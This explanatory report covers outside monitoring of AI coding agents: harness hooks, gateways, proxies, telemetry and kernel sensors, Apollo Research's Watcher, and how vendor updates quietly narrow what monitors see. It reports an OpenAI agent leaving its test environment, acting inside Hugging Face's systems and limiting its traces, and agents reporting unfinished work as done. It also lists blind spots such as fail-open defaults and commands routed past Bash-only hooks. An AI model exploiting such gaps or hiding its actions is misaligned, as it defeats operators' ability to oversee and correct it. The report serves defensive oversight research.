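# Independent oversight of AI agents that runs on vendor-controlled interfaces

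## How outside tools watch coding agents

Independent oversight of an AI agent means that someone other than the company that makes the agent records, tests or blocks what it does. Much of this work concerns coding agents, in which a language model writes code, runs commands and edits files to complete a task described in ordinary language. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI. The vendor is the company that makes the agent and defines its interfaces, and the operator is the organisation or person that deploys it. A coding agent on a developer's laptop can often reach the same files, passwords and servers as the developer, so operators have reason to want a check on it, and some want one that is independent of the vendor.

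### Why nobody can read every action

A language model on its own only produces text. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, describe a coding agent as a model together with a harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and carries out its requests. To make a request, known as a tool call, the model outputs the name of a tool and the details, for instance the shell (the program that runs typed commands) and the command to run. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the model's next input, and the loop continues until the model returns a final answer. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a harness also has to settle which tools the model may use, with what permissions, where commands run, and when a person must approve a risky command.

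*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their own daily work. A session is one continuous exchange with the agent and may contain several tasks. The average session had 101 tool calls and the median only 25, but one in ten had at least 176 and one in a hundred at least 1,438. The shorter half of the sessions, with 25 calls or fewer each, can therefore account for no more than about an eighth of all the calls. Most of what these agents do happens in sessions that few people would read line by line. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of agents that run in the cloud on GitHub, contains 28.5 million calls and has a lower average of 45.6 per session. Shell commands make up 37% of the calls.

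The obvious safeguard is to have the agent ask before it acts. Claude Code asked its user before running a command or modifying a file until Anthropic began to change the default in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little because most prompts concern harmless commands, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

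Anthropic published these figures in support of its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own code, and people may well be more careful in real projects. Low stakes do less to explain the fall within a session, though, because the stakes did not change during the session.

### One command, from request to refusal

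The alternative is a monitor, software that records or judges an agent's actions and may be able to block them. A monitor needs an interception point, a place where it can see or stop an action. The usual one is a hook, a fixed point built into the harness at which the harness runs outside code. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* works through an example.

Suppose the model requests the command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a build folder and everything in it. The operator has registered a hook on the event `PreToolUse`, which occurs after the model has requested a tool call and before the harness carries it out. Claude Code first compares the tool's name with the hook's filter. The filter names Bash, the shell tool, so it matches. A narrower condition then limits the hook to `rm` commands, and that matches too. (For `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, this condition would fail and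 the hook would never start.)

Claude Code starts the operator's script and passes it a structured record containing the session's identifier, the working folder, the tool's name and the full command. The script finds the text `rm -rf` in the command and prints a decision to deny the call, with the reason "Destructive command blocked by hook". Claude Code then blocks the command and shows the model the reason. The model can look for another way to do the task. If the command had been `rm file.txt`, the script would have ended without printing anything. Claude Code would not have treated this as approval and would have applied its ordinary permission rules, which could still have stopped the call.

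A build folder usually holds only files that a compiler can produce again, so this refusal protects very little. The script matches text and cannot tell a disposable folder from somebody's only copy of their data. Hooks can do better, and one that gives a usable reason for its refusal can correct the agent as well as stop it. Sharma and colleagues built a hook that looks up every third-party package an agent tries to add, blocks outdated or non-existent versions, and returns a message naming the current release. In 39 of the 42 Claude Code runs where the agent first chose an outdated version, it ended up using the latest one.

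In the example, the operator wrote a short script and Anthropic defined the rest, including when the event fires, which fields the record contains and what happens after a "deny".

### Observing, blocking and failing

Not all hooks block an agent's actions. *SemaClaw* (2026) contrasts an audit-log hook, which records every tool call, with a guardrail hook, which blocks the deletion of files in protected folders. What a hook can do also depends on when it runs. Anthropic lists 33 hook events for Claude Code, and at 16 of them a hook's stop signal can block or hold back what would otherwise happen. A hook that runs after a tool call can still send the model a comment, but the files have already changed.

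Observation can run in the background, so a broken observer leaves a gap in the record but doesn't stop the work. A blocking monitor makes the agent wait for an answer, so somebody has to decide in advance whether the action goes ahead (fail-open) or is blocked (fail-closed) when no usable answer comes. Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open by default. If the script is missing, crashes or exceeds its time limit (ten minutes for most hooks that run a script), the call continues to the ordinary permission rules. An operator can make a given hook fail closed with the setting `onFailure: "block"`, but a fault in the monitor then stops the developers' work as well. If they lose an afternoon that way, they will probably ask for the monitor's removal.

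### Watcher

The main example of an outside monitor is Watcher, from the British AI safety company Apollo Research. The company's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), which introduced Watcher that February, says the tool is needed because human attention becomes the bottleneck once a company runs hundreds of agents.

Apollo Research's *Blocking and trailing review* describes two ways that Watcher reviews sessions. Blocking review evaluates individual tool calls before they run. It works in stages because the agent has to wait for the result. Fixed rules settle the easy cases, then a small, fast model approves whatever it scores as low-risk, and a stronger model scores the rest from 1 to 10. Thresholds set by the operator determine whether a call then runs, goes to the developer for a decision, or fails. Trailing review examines the whole session afterward and suits faults that no single call reveals,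 such as an agent reporting an unfinished task as complete. It never blocks anything, and its findings go to people, not to the agent.

The scores are meant to supply the judgement that the build-folder script lacks. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* defines severity as the loss of control that an action causes or reveals. It tells the scoring model to consider factors such as whether the user authorised the action, how many people it affects and whether anyone can reverse it. Ordinary edits and test runs score 1, overwriting the main branch of a shared code repository scores 7, and exposing passwords scores 9.

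Apollo reports that Watcher's default configuration catches 92.9% of high-severity actions (those rated 8 to 10), including all of those rated 9 or 10, and falsely flags fewer than 1% of benign ones. It adds 3–5% to the cost of running the agent and 6–8% to the time. In Apollo's internal traffic, the fixed rules settle 55% of actions, about 6% reach the stronger model, and Watcher blocks fewer than one in a thousand. At the average session length in Zhu and colleagues' logs, that would be less than one blocked action in ten sessions, which a developer could tolerate.

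The detection figure deserves more caution than the cost figure. It comes from 1,965 tool calls that Apollo constructed by inserting failures into real sessions. One researcher labelled just over a hundred attack steps by hand, and Apollo used those labels to calibrate the models that labelled the rest. Apollo also chose its models and thresholds by their results on its own evaluations, which tends to inflate the results. The headline rates describe the two ends of the scale, but the default threshold is 6, in the middle, where reasonable people could disagree about many actions. The results are good evidence that the method works on the kinds of failure Apollo inserted, but weaker evidence that it works on others.

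Watcher can run in observe mode, which grades calls without delaying them, or in enforce mode, where its decisions take effect. If grading fails in enforce mode, the default is to ask the developer whether to allow the call. This is a sensible compromise for an occasional fault, but during a long outage it would bring back the stream of prompts that people approve without reading. If the Watcher program on the developer's machine stops responding, calls that need grading fail closed after a brief wait.

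Apollo Research's *Technical Details for Teams* describes Watcher's integration with coding agents as "hook-based". Different agents expose different events, so supporting another agent generally means writing a new package of hooks, while the rules and scoring stay the same. Watcher evaluates every Claude Code tool call before it runs. Codex raises only some calls for approval, so the others run without a prior decision, though Watcher still records them. According to Apollo Research's *Supported agents*, Copilot CLI logs a developer's answer to a permission prompt, whereas Claude Code and Codex do not report a developer's approval to Watcher. Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring* also mentions an alternative to hooks, model gateways, which are servers that an agent's requests pass through.

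### Who the overseer works for

An independent overseer is any party, other than the vendor, that watches or tests the agent. These parties have different goals and get their access from different sources.

A monitor like Watcher serves the operator. It needs to see each action before it takes effect, see enough of the conversation to judge whether the user wanted that action, and have a way to stop it. The operator can grant much of this alone by installing hooks on its own machines and locking the settings so that individual developers cannot change them. But the operator can only grant access that the vendor has built, so it cannot give the monitor an event that the harness does not fire.

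Public-interest researchers and evaluators want to know how agents behave in general, so they need many sessions from many users in a comparable form. Users can donate some of this data. Zhu and colleagues relied on logs that Claude Code and Codex save by default, and found that both products store the model's reasoning only in encrypted form. In *AgentLogs*, a quarter of the sessions do not record which model ran. Users cannot fill such gaps, because the vendor or the platform decides what goes into the log.

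Evaluators also want to examine what happens inside the vendor, which requires the vendor's permission. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for access equivalent to an employee's. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, before release, and an outsider who tests only the finished model cannot check whether the company's monitors cover all its deployments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a limited version, in which six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months under agreed rules of access. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of the work, which is valuable because readers of the results can then learn what the evaluators were unable to examine. Apollo also sells operators a monitor that has to work with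 OpenAI's agent, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the company it is evaluating.

A regulator has to establish whether a company has followed the law, and seldom needs to stop an individual command. It needs reliable records, prompt incident reports and some way to test the company's account, and it can demand these only as far as a statute allows. Not every public body is a regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, is a government research organisation that tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) counts both tracking agents in use and working out afterwards what happened in an incident as oversight. A regulator usually gets involved after an incident, so it depends on what somebody else's systems recorded at the time.

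Outside tools that watch a coding agent through hooks on an operator's machine depend on an interface the vendor can change. In an ordinary software update, the vendor can rename an event, remove a field from the record or exempt a kind of tool call. Any of these changes can keep a tool from seeing part of what the agent does, even if the vendor didn't intend to shut anyone out. A law that obliges the vendor to hand over its records, or a contract that admits evaluators to its offices, does not by itself keep those hooks working.

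## Where a monitor can attach and what it can see

An agent's action passes through several pieces of software between the model's request and its effect on a disk or a remote server, and a monitor can attach at most of them. Inside the agent are hooks and wrappers (checking code that a developer puts around each tool). Outside it, there may be a gateway in front of the tool servers and a proxy on the network. The harness may also export an activity log. Beneath all of these is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program must call to open a file, start another program or make a connection.

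The same action can look very different depending on where the monitor attaches. When an agent asks to delete a build folder with `rm -rf /tmp/build`, a hook receives the full command, a tool gateway receives nothing, and a monitor at the kernel records a series of file deletions.

| Interception point | What a monitor sees there | What it misses | Can it block? | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
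| Wrapper in the agent's code | The tool, its arguments and often the whole conversation | Tools that nobody wrapped | Yes | Whoever owns the agent's code |
| Hook in the harness | The tool, its arguments, the session and the working folder | Actions for which the harness fires no event | Yes, at events where the vendor allows it | The vendor defines it; the operator registers code on it |
| Gateway in front of tool servers | Requests to those servers and their replies | Shell commands, local files, direct connections | Yes | The operator, if it controls the route to the servers |
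| Network proxy | Destinations, and contents it can decrypt | Everything that stays on the machine | Yes | Whoever runs the network |
| Exported activity log | What the harness reports about itself | Redacted content; effects outside the agent | No | The vendor defines it; the operator switches it on |
| Kernel | Files opened, programs started, connections made | The tool, the session and the purpose | Yes, by fixed rules | Whoever runs the machine |

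### Inside the agent

A wrapper can see the most. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for software that checks agents' actions, notes that code inside the agent can read the user's original request, the conversation so far, the agent's memory and, in some frameworks, the model's reasoning. A wrapper could therefore check whether the developer had asked for a clean build before letting the agent delete the folder. But it covers only the tools that someone remembered to wrap, and it requires access to the agent's code. An operator that writes its own agent has this access, but one that buys a finished product usually must rely on hooks.

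A hook occupies much the same position, except that the vendor decides what passes through it. According to Anthropic, hooks in Claude Code also run inside subagents (agents that the main one starts for part of a task), and the record identifies which subagent made the call. But the hook receives only the command, not its consequences. If the command starts a program, the program's later actions trigger no further hook events. Anthropic also describes the filter that selects particular shell commands as best-effort, and advises operators to put hard prohibitions in Claude Code's permission rules instead.

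Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes hooks in daily use at the company, which sells software for searching logs. Elastic installed a recording script on more than 1,100 of its own machines that run the coding agent Cursor, and collected over 13 million events in about two months. The script approves every action and records it. From these records, the company learned that its agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands, and that they used more than 300 different tool servers, 86% of which had only one or two users.

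The deployment also had unintended gaps. Cursor reads its hook configuration only when it starts, so Elastic's management software reported success on machines that were sending nothing. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, although Elastic could notice a machine that is active but sending no data. The record also leaves out prompts and model responses, partly because Elastic wanted to assure its engineers that nobody was reading their conversations.

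The information a monitor can get from a hook therefore depends on the product. Agentic Software Engineering's *Hooks*, an online guide that compares Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, lists Cursor as the only one of the three with events for the model's intermediate thoughts.

### On the way out of the machine

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tool servers. An operator can have the agent send its requests to a gateway instead of directly to the servers. The gateway checks each request against the operator's policy and forwards those the policy permits. Because the requests follow a fixed format, the gateway can read which tool is being called and with what arguments. It also fails closed without any special setting, since calls cannot reach the servers when the gateway is down.

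Little of an agent's activity passes through a tool gateway. Errico lists shell commands, local files and direct connections among the things a gateway does not cover. The gateway also usually lacks the user's original request. Coding agents work mainly through shell commands and local files, so for them a tool gateway can only supplement other monitoring.

A model gateway sits between the harness and the model, so it can see the model's requests and the results of its tools. It can't see anything the harness does without consulting the model, such as asking the developer for permission. Agentic Software Engineering recommended gateways until about a year ago and now favours hooks, on the grounds that a gateway can't see what happens on the developer's machine. This is slightly overstated, because the tool results show some of what happens there.

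A network proxy needs the least cooperation from the agent. The operator can block all other routes out of the machine, so that even programs the agent starts must use the proxy or fail to connect. The proxy can enforce a list of permitted destinations. It can't see local actions, such as deleting a folder, and encryption limits what it can see of network traffic. Encrypted traffic to the model's servers looks the same whether the agent has just summarised a help file or read a file of passwords.

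### The agent's own log

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for exporting records of what software does, and the main coding agents support it. The operator switches the export on and names a server to receive the data. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code redacts the user's prompts and the details of tool calls by default. The folder deletion would appear as a shell call, without the command, unless the operator had enabled those details. Administrators can lock the destination so that developers cannot redirect the data, but they have to lock the on-off settings separately. If the receiving server is unreachable, the agent by default keeps working and drops the data without raising an error.

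Kovrr's *What OpenTelemetry Can and Cannot Tell You About Your AI Agents* (2026) compares the telemetry that five agents exported for the same task. Four of the five recorded the shell command and its output, which is more than most security tools on the same machine could have recorded. The agents were harder to compare with each other because the share of fields that used OpenTelemetry's own names for AI activity ranged from 5% to 100%. A search that works for one agent can therefore return nothing for another, without an error.

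Whether a monitor can see that a person approved a call depends on which interface the vendor chose for reporting it. In Kovrr's test, Claude Code and Codex logged whether somebody had approved a call, and Copilot CLI did not. Watcher receives this information through hooks from Copilot CLI but not from the other two, so an operator that wants it from all three agents has to collect both logs and hook data.

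Kovrr has a more basic objection, that the monitored agent writes its own log. An agent with logging switched off produces no entries, just like an idle agent. The log also records only the attempt, so a successful command that destroys production data has the same form as a harmless one. Kovrr sells a product that matches agent logs against other records, and none of its test sessions involved an agent that was trying to hide. But Kovrr reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent left its test environment, carried out about 17,600 actions inside the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and limited the traces it left there.

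### How many actions each point reaches

Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, tried to count what each placement misses. They listed 15 action paths, the routes by which a model's decision can take effect, such as a program that the harness starts, a direct network connection or a request to a remote tool server. They then worked out which paths cross the monitor in each of eight placements, ranging from no monitor, through various gateways and checks in the harness, to the kernel.

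By this analysis, a basic gateway checks one path, or three if the operator also routes local tool servers through it. The harness's own permission checks cover five, and a monitor in the kernel reaches 13. Of the remaining two, the kernel monitor can't detect a tool that works purely in the harness's memory, because the tool never involves the kernel. Whether it detects a job that the agent hands to a scheduler depends on which kernel events it watches.

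Five paths escape every placement above the kernel:

- file and network operations that the harness's process performs directly
- traffic through another program on the same machine
- jobs handed to a scheduler
- processes that outlive the call that started them
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

Combining a hook with a gateway gives the operator more information about the actions it already sees, but doesn't make these five visible. The researchers classified existing products and found that most use the narrower placements. They found only one kernel-level policy tool to test.

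The count for the harness may be too low for some agents. Toyoda and colleagues give Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files as examples of the direct operations that harness checks miss. But Anthropic's documentation describes a hook event that fires before every ordinary tool call, and gives examples of hooks for file edits. The researchers tested two other agents, Pi and OpenClaw, and their analysis may well fit those better. They also drew up the list of paths themselves, with help from two AI models, so it could be incomplete.

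To check the analysis, the researchers ran a fixed set of 15 actions under each placement. A script replayed the actions without a language model, so every run was the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared this record with each monitor's log of decisions. Above the kernel, the results matched the predictions. But the actions exercised only four of the 15 paths, so the findings for the other 11 rest on reasoning alone.

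The kernel tool, ActPlane, checked fewer actions than a monitor in the kernel could. It checked seven of the 15 actions and missed eight, including all seven calls to tool servers, because it did not monitor the kernel events that would have revealed them. It also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions the researchers mention trying. A combination of harness checks and a gateway checked the seven tool calls and missed the other eight actions. Going by these counts, the two together would have covered 14 of the 15, though nobody ran them together.

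Here, "checked" means only that the monitor had an opportunity to decide. The study did not measure whether the decision was good.

### One policy at four points

A monitor can misread an action even when the action passes through it. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested whether a single policy produces the same decisions at a wrapper, a hook, a tool gateway and a network proxy. In Shaw's system, Oathpost, code at each point translates the action into a query to one central policy service and then applies the decision. Shaw ran 1,540 test cases, most of them generated to contain awkward values such as unusual spellings of network addresses, and compared the other three points with the wrapper.

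Wherever another attachment point could carry a case, its decision, reasons and audit record agreed with the wrapper's. Each run included 1,865 such comparisons, only 347 of which involved the hook. Shaw found one defect. In five cases with very large whole numbers, the code behind the hook failed before consulting the policy service. In a fail-closed session, it refused the call and recorded no decision. In a fail-open session, which is the system's default, it did not stop the call, and the only trace was a higher count of missing decisions. The defect was in Shaw's own code, not a vendor's interface, so a monitor can fail even when the hook it is attached to is stable.

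The hook could not carry 1,188 of the cases (77%), but the test set-up accounts for 857 of these. It presented every action as a call to an outside tool server and never as one of the coding agent's own file or web tools, so the hook had no file path or destination to pass on. The hook code itself could not have carried the other 331 cases, about a fifth of the total. The equivalent figure is 317 for the gateway and 367 for the proxy, so the three differ much less than their headline totals do. Shaw separated the two causes by reading the code and did not measure the missing cases. Many of the limits not caused by the set-up concern who is acting, for example when a credential expires or on whose behalf an agent has received its task.

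When a rule cannot apply, Oathpost marks it as "not applicable" and lets the call through. If an operator approves a short list of destinations but enforces it only at a tool gateway with no destination settings, the operator has no control over destinations there. The operator could learn this from the decision log, but not from the policy file.

In another test, Shaw removed the arguments from requests on their way to the policy service. The decision stayed the same in 97 of 217 cases, and in those cases Shaw detected the loss only by comparing the request the service received with the one the caller had made. So a monitor can lose part of its input while it continues to allow and block requests as before. An operator who watches only the decisions would not notice the loss until a rule depended on the missing field.

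The delays were small, with a median decision time of 39.5 milliseconds at the wrapper, 43.9 at the hook, 54.7 at the proxy and 91.8 at the gateway. They add up to between four and nine seconds over a session of average length in Zhu and colleagues' logs. All the timings come from one laptop, and the hook's figure leaves out the time the coding agent takes to start the hook. Oathpost applies fixed rules, so a monitor that consults a language model would take longer.

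Shaw built the system, its test suite and the cases, and used no real coding agent. I read the agreement as evidence that one policy can work consistently at several points, not that it does so in other products.

### Meaning against independence

The kernel is the interception point that depends least on the agent's vendor, because no update to the agent can change how Linux opens a file, but it also gives the monitor the least information for judging an action. When the agent deletes the build folder, a kernel monitor sees that a process descended from the agent removed certain files. It can't see the developer's instructions, so it can't distinguish a routine clean-up from a serious mistake. Errico concludes that kernel monitoring alone can enforce fixed prohibitions, such as keeping every program out of a given folder, but not rules that depend on what the user wanted. Watcher could not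 compute its severity scores from kernel records, because the scores take into account whether the user authorised an action.

A hook supplies much of that meaning, but only in the events and fields that the vendor provides. An operator that wants both meaning and independence can run both kinds of monitor, as Toyoda and colleagues recommend. The operator still depends on the vendor, because a kernel record does not identify the tool call behind an operation, and the operator must match it against a record from the harness. Kernel records are also noisy because they include activity from unrelated programs.

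The combination is still useful as a check on the hook. If a file changes and no hook event accounts for it, the operator knows that something is missing, even without knowing why the agent acted. Kovrr makes a similar case for matching an agent's log against cloud services' audit logs, which the agent does not write.

Kernel monitoring also depends on the operating system and on whoever operates the machine. The tools in these studies use a Linux technique, while Elastic's developers work on macOS, Windows and Linux, so such a tool would have covered only some of the company's machines. Only a machine's operator can install anything in its kernel, so a researcher or regulator who wants kernel-level records has to get them from the operator.

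### Agents that run in the vendor's cloud

Sometimes the operator does not run the machine either, as with the GitHub agents in *AgentLogs*. Claude Code's cloud sessions run by default on infrastructure that Anthropic manages. Anthropic copies the code repository to one of its virtual machines, runs the operator's setup script, applies the chosen level of internet access and starts the agent. The operator can change the script and the access level, but it has no machine of its own on the route where it could put a kernel sensor or a proxy.

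In Errico's comparison of architectures, the operator of a vendor-hosted agent controls "policy only". It can write the rules, but the vendor's software has to apply them. The operator must trust that the vendor consults the hook before every action and waits for the answer, and has no independent record to check this against. If the vendor offers no hooks, the operator can still place checks on any of its own tools and services that the agent calls, but it would see only those calls.

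Claude Code's cloud sessions allow some outside monitoring. According to Anthropic, they fire the same hook events as sessions on a laptop, but they do not run hooks that exist only in a developer's local settings file. Operators can also export activity logs from the cloud if the session's network settings allow it to reach the receiving server. Central settings can configure this export for most sessions, but for Claude Tag, the version that staff call on in shared channels, the operator has to configure it in the cloud environment itself. Hooks and log exports are both useful, but they work only as long as Anthropic's software runs them on Anthropic's machines.

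An operator can regain some of the lower interception points by supplying the machines. Anthropic's self-hosted environments, in public beta for business customers, run cloud sessions on the operator's own computers. The operator builds the system image and controls the network, so it can install a kernel sensor and a proxy. Code and build files stay on the operator's machines, but Anthropic still receives the session's content.

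Claude Code normally ignores the administrator's hooks in the system image if it also receives centrally delivered settings. Machines that send their model requests through Amazon's or Google's cloud do not receive those central settings. An operator with both kinds of machine could easily assume, wrongly, that one set of hooks covers them all.

Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a setup for agents that companies build on Anthropic's platform, in which the tools run on the operator's infrastructure while Anthropic still runs the agent. The operator can then observe files and connections directly, but the software that decides on each tool call stays with Anthropic. Anthropic also offers an option to self-host the whole service.

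Anthropic's *Run Claude Code sessions on your own compute* tells customers who self-host to plan for engineers who will be responsible for the setup and its maintenance. A small company that cannot spare them will probably leave its agents in the vendor's cloud and rely on whatever hooks and logs the vendor provides there.

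## How a vendor can narrow access without withdrawing it

Vendor control is the power to change an interface unilaterally and without notice. A vendor can withdraw an interface, or narrow it by leaving it in place but letting outsiders see or do less through it. Narrowing is harder to notice because the operator's monitor still starts, receives events and blocks what it recognises.

An interface can become narrower in at least seven ways:

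- The vendor adds a feature whose actions the interface does not report.
- It changes the format or the meaning of the data.
- It lets actions go ahead by default when a monitor fails.
- It shows less of the model's reasoning.
- It changes the terms or the price of access.
- It limits who may connect, or what a connected program may do.
- It favours its own monitor over outside ones.

Most of the dated examples here come from Claude Code. They show what kinds of change occur, but they don't show that Anthropic narrows access more than OpenAI, Cursor or GitHub. Claude Code also changes very fast, with updates listed on 18 of the 28 days from 14 October to 10 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

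### A new tool that old hooks missed

In the week of 6–10 April 2026, Anthropic added a tool called Monitor to Claude Code, in version 2.1.98. According to Anthropic's *Week 15 · April 6–10, 2026* (2026), the tool lets the agent watch something in the background, such as a server's log, and react as each event arrives. It does not oversee the agent, despite its name. The agent gives Monitor a shell command to run, much as it would give one to Bash.

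Operators usually filter hooks by tool name. A Bash hook did not run when the agent sent a similar command through Monitor. Anthropic now documents that Bash hooks also run on Monitor's shell commands, but only from version 2.1.314.

The changelog entries for that autumn have dates but no version numbers, so the date of version 2.1.314 has to be estimated from nearby releases. The changelog lists a limit on 19 October that Anthropic's documentation ties to version 2.1.304. oaoage's *Claude Code の版ごとの変更点（日本語）* (2026), an unofficial Japanese list of releases, dates version 2.1.323 to 12 November. Version 2.1.314 came out between the two, perhaps on 30 October, when Anthropic made a related change to hook conditions that name Monitor. Hooks written only for Bash therefore missed these commands for more than six months.

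The gap was much shorter for operators who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, or who switch telemetry off. They did not get Monitor until 23 October, so their hooks could have missed it for at most three weeks. The same update blocked long waits in ordinary foreground commands, which gave the agent another reason to use Monitor.

A hook that named Monitor, or matched every tool, could probably detect Monitor calls all along. Anthropic documents that `PreToolUse` fires on every tool call except the one that ends a conversation. The change of 30 October altered how conditions naming Monitor match commands, which implies that hooks could already name it. The online skills.sh guide *monitor tool* also includes a sample hook for it, but that doesn't show that the hook worked. A test on an old version would settle the question.

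The size of the gap thus depended on how the operator had written the filter. It would be unfair to call a Bash filter careless, because Anthropic's own example of a hook that blocks destructive commands uses one. A monitor that receives every call can still have the same gap if its rules name only Bash. Apollo Research's *Watcher* includes a sample rule that sends forced changes to a shared code repository to a person for approval, and the rule applies to the tool named Bash. It would miss the same command sent through the Monitor tool unless Watcher treats the two tools alike.

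Anthropic's repair is partial. A Bash hook can now deny a Monitor command or have Claude Code ask the user, but it cannot approve or rewrite one. Bash hooks that run after a call still do not run for Monitor. No Bash hook covers Monitor's other mode, which listens to a network connection instead of running a command. On 6 November, Anthropic made that mode follow any permission rule that covers every Bash command, so an operator can restrict it with such a rule.

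A similar gap could open on Windows. Version 2.1.84 added an opt-in PowerShell tool alongside Bash, and by 16 April Anthropic was rolling it out progressively, according to its *Changelog* (2026). A filter that names only Bash does not match PowerShell, so an operator could start missing commands without having changed anything.

Contrary to its documentation, Cursor did not run hooks for every tool. In a forum thread, *Cursor CLI AskQuestion tool skips preToolUse and postToolUse hooks*, a user reported that the agent's tool for asking questions triggered neither the hook that should run before every tool nor the one that should run after. Cursor confirmed the bug in both its editor and its command-line program, and said there was no workaround. A staff member had already acknowledged the problem in an earlier thread, which had closed for inactivity. These missing events probably matter less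 than missing shell commands would, but without them a monitor may have no record of what the user gave the agent permission to do.

### Changes to the data and to a hook's powers

Until version 2.1.101, released on 10 April 2026, Claude Code ignored an entire settings file if the file contained a single unrecognised hook event name. If an operator added a newly introduced event to a file shared by all its machines, any machine running a version that predated the event would have dropped every other hook in the file. Anthropic's fix removed one of the more dangerous ways a format change could disable a monitor.

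Smaller changes can distort a record without emptying it. On 9 November, Anthropic stopped counting two of its built-in hooks in some hook telemetry, so an operator's chart could show a drop in hook activity even though the agents were working as before.

Ten days later, in version 2.1.328, administrators' `PostToolUse` hooks stopped firing for calls that Claude Code refused before they ran. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's release notes, which include this change. The change fits the event's definition, since the event is meant for calls that have succeeded. But an overseer who built a log on it loses the refused attempts, which may be the entries most worth reading. Another event, `PostToolBatch`, still includes most of them but doesn't mark them as refused.

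Anthropic has also reduced what hooks may do in cloud sessions of Cowork, its agent for office work. From 14 October, a hook that approves a request can no longer change the session's permission mode at the same time. From 30 October, a hook can no longer approve a call to an outside tool server, which instead goes to Anthropic's classifier or a permission prompt. From 9 November, a hook can no longer replace the user's answer to a question or the text of a plan before the model reads it.

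All three changes limit a hook's power to approve or rewrite, but not its power to observe or deny. The changelog gives no reason, but the obvious one is the danger of a malicious hook, which could come from a plugin or a file in a code repository and then approve actions or insert text as if the user had written it. The restriction also makes legitimate monitors less useful. Watcher approves low-risk calls so that developers do not have to, and a monitor whose approvals no longer count can only add interruptions.

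Some changes that month made Claude Code more cautious, but one made it less so. From 9 November, tool calls from mods, which are plugins that run inside Claude Code's own process, no longer trigger a permission prompt, even where the user's own rules require one. Deny rules and the organisation's policy still apply. An operator that relied on permission prompts to stop actions now has fewer chances to do so.

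### What outsiders have gained

Since introducing hooks in 2025, vendors have expanded them far more than they have cut them back. Anthropic added hooks to Claude Code that summer, and Cursor added its own that autumn. In October 2025, Anthropic's documentation had a short list of hook events, starting with those before and after a tool call. Hooks have been able to modify a tool's input since 8 October 2025, according to Claude Fast, an unofficial copy of the release notes. By November 2026 the list had 33 events, and in December Anthropic added one that fires when the agent is interrupted and identifies whether a person, another session or the system interrupted it.

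The number of events is a poor measure of coverage. Only six of the 33 deal with tool calls in general, and many of the others concern housekeeping, such as changing folders or shortening a long conversation. The gap around Monitor opened while the list of events was growing. But some additions fill a need. Anthropic's *Changelog* shows that version 2.1.251 added two events for a change of model, one of which can block the switch. Without them, a monitor could approve a session running one model and keep watching after it had switched to another.

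The handling of hook failures has improved more clearly. Hooks had existed for more than a year before version 2.1.295 let operators block an action when a script or web-based hook fails. Anthropic extended the option on 3 November to hooks that developers build into their own programs, and on 19 November to hooks that call a tool server. By default, most hooks still let the action go ahead when they fail, so the option doesn't help operators who don't know about it.

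The default can depend on other software on the machine. On Windows computers without Git Bash, a Unix-style shell, certain hooks block the action when they fail. Installing Git Bash makes the same hooks allow the action when they fail, unless the operator has set the option explicitly.

Administrators have gained firmer control over developers' machines. Besides protecting their own hooks, they can use a setting called `allowManagedHooksOnly` to block hooks that developers or projects add. This setting helps an outside monitor only if the administrator has chosen that monitor. If a researcher asks individual developers to install a recording hook, the setting blocks it. In this case the operator limits who may connect, using a control that the vendor built.

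The records have become fuller too. Since 14 October, the session transcripts that Claude Code saves on a user's machine have included the instructions and tool descriptions sent with each request to the model. Anthropic says it made this change so that a request can be reproduced exactly from a transcript the user chooses to share. Researchers who depend on donated logs would want this. On the same day, Anthropic added OpenTelemetry's standard names for AI activity to one kind of record, which should ease the mismatch Kovrr found between agents.

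Anthropic has also started to report some silent failures. Version 2.1.327 lists hook filters that never match anything, so an operator can now discover a misspelled tool name. Version 2.1.328 warns when telemetry has no destination and would probably be lost. Neither warning identifies tools that the operator doesn't already know about.

### Other harnesses and the model's reasoning

An operator can avoid the vendor's hooks by running the model in another company's harness or its own, where it can put a check around every tool. The vendor can make this more expensive without changing its hooks. In January 2026, Anthropic began blocking third-party harnesses, such as OpenCode, that signed in with customers' Claude subscriptions. In April, its subscriptions stopped covering tools such as OpenClaw. Customers could still use these harnesses if they paid for each request to the model.

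Anthropic said that such tools produced unusual traffic without the telemetry it uses to diagnose problems, and that it had not designed its subscriptions for the way people used them. Both reasons are believable. A fixed monthly price suits a person who types requests, but a vendor can lose money at that price on a program that runs all day. Neither reason concerns monitoring, but the change raised the price of the arrangement that gives the vendor the least control, including for operators that want their own interception points.

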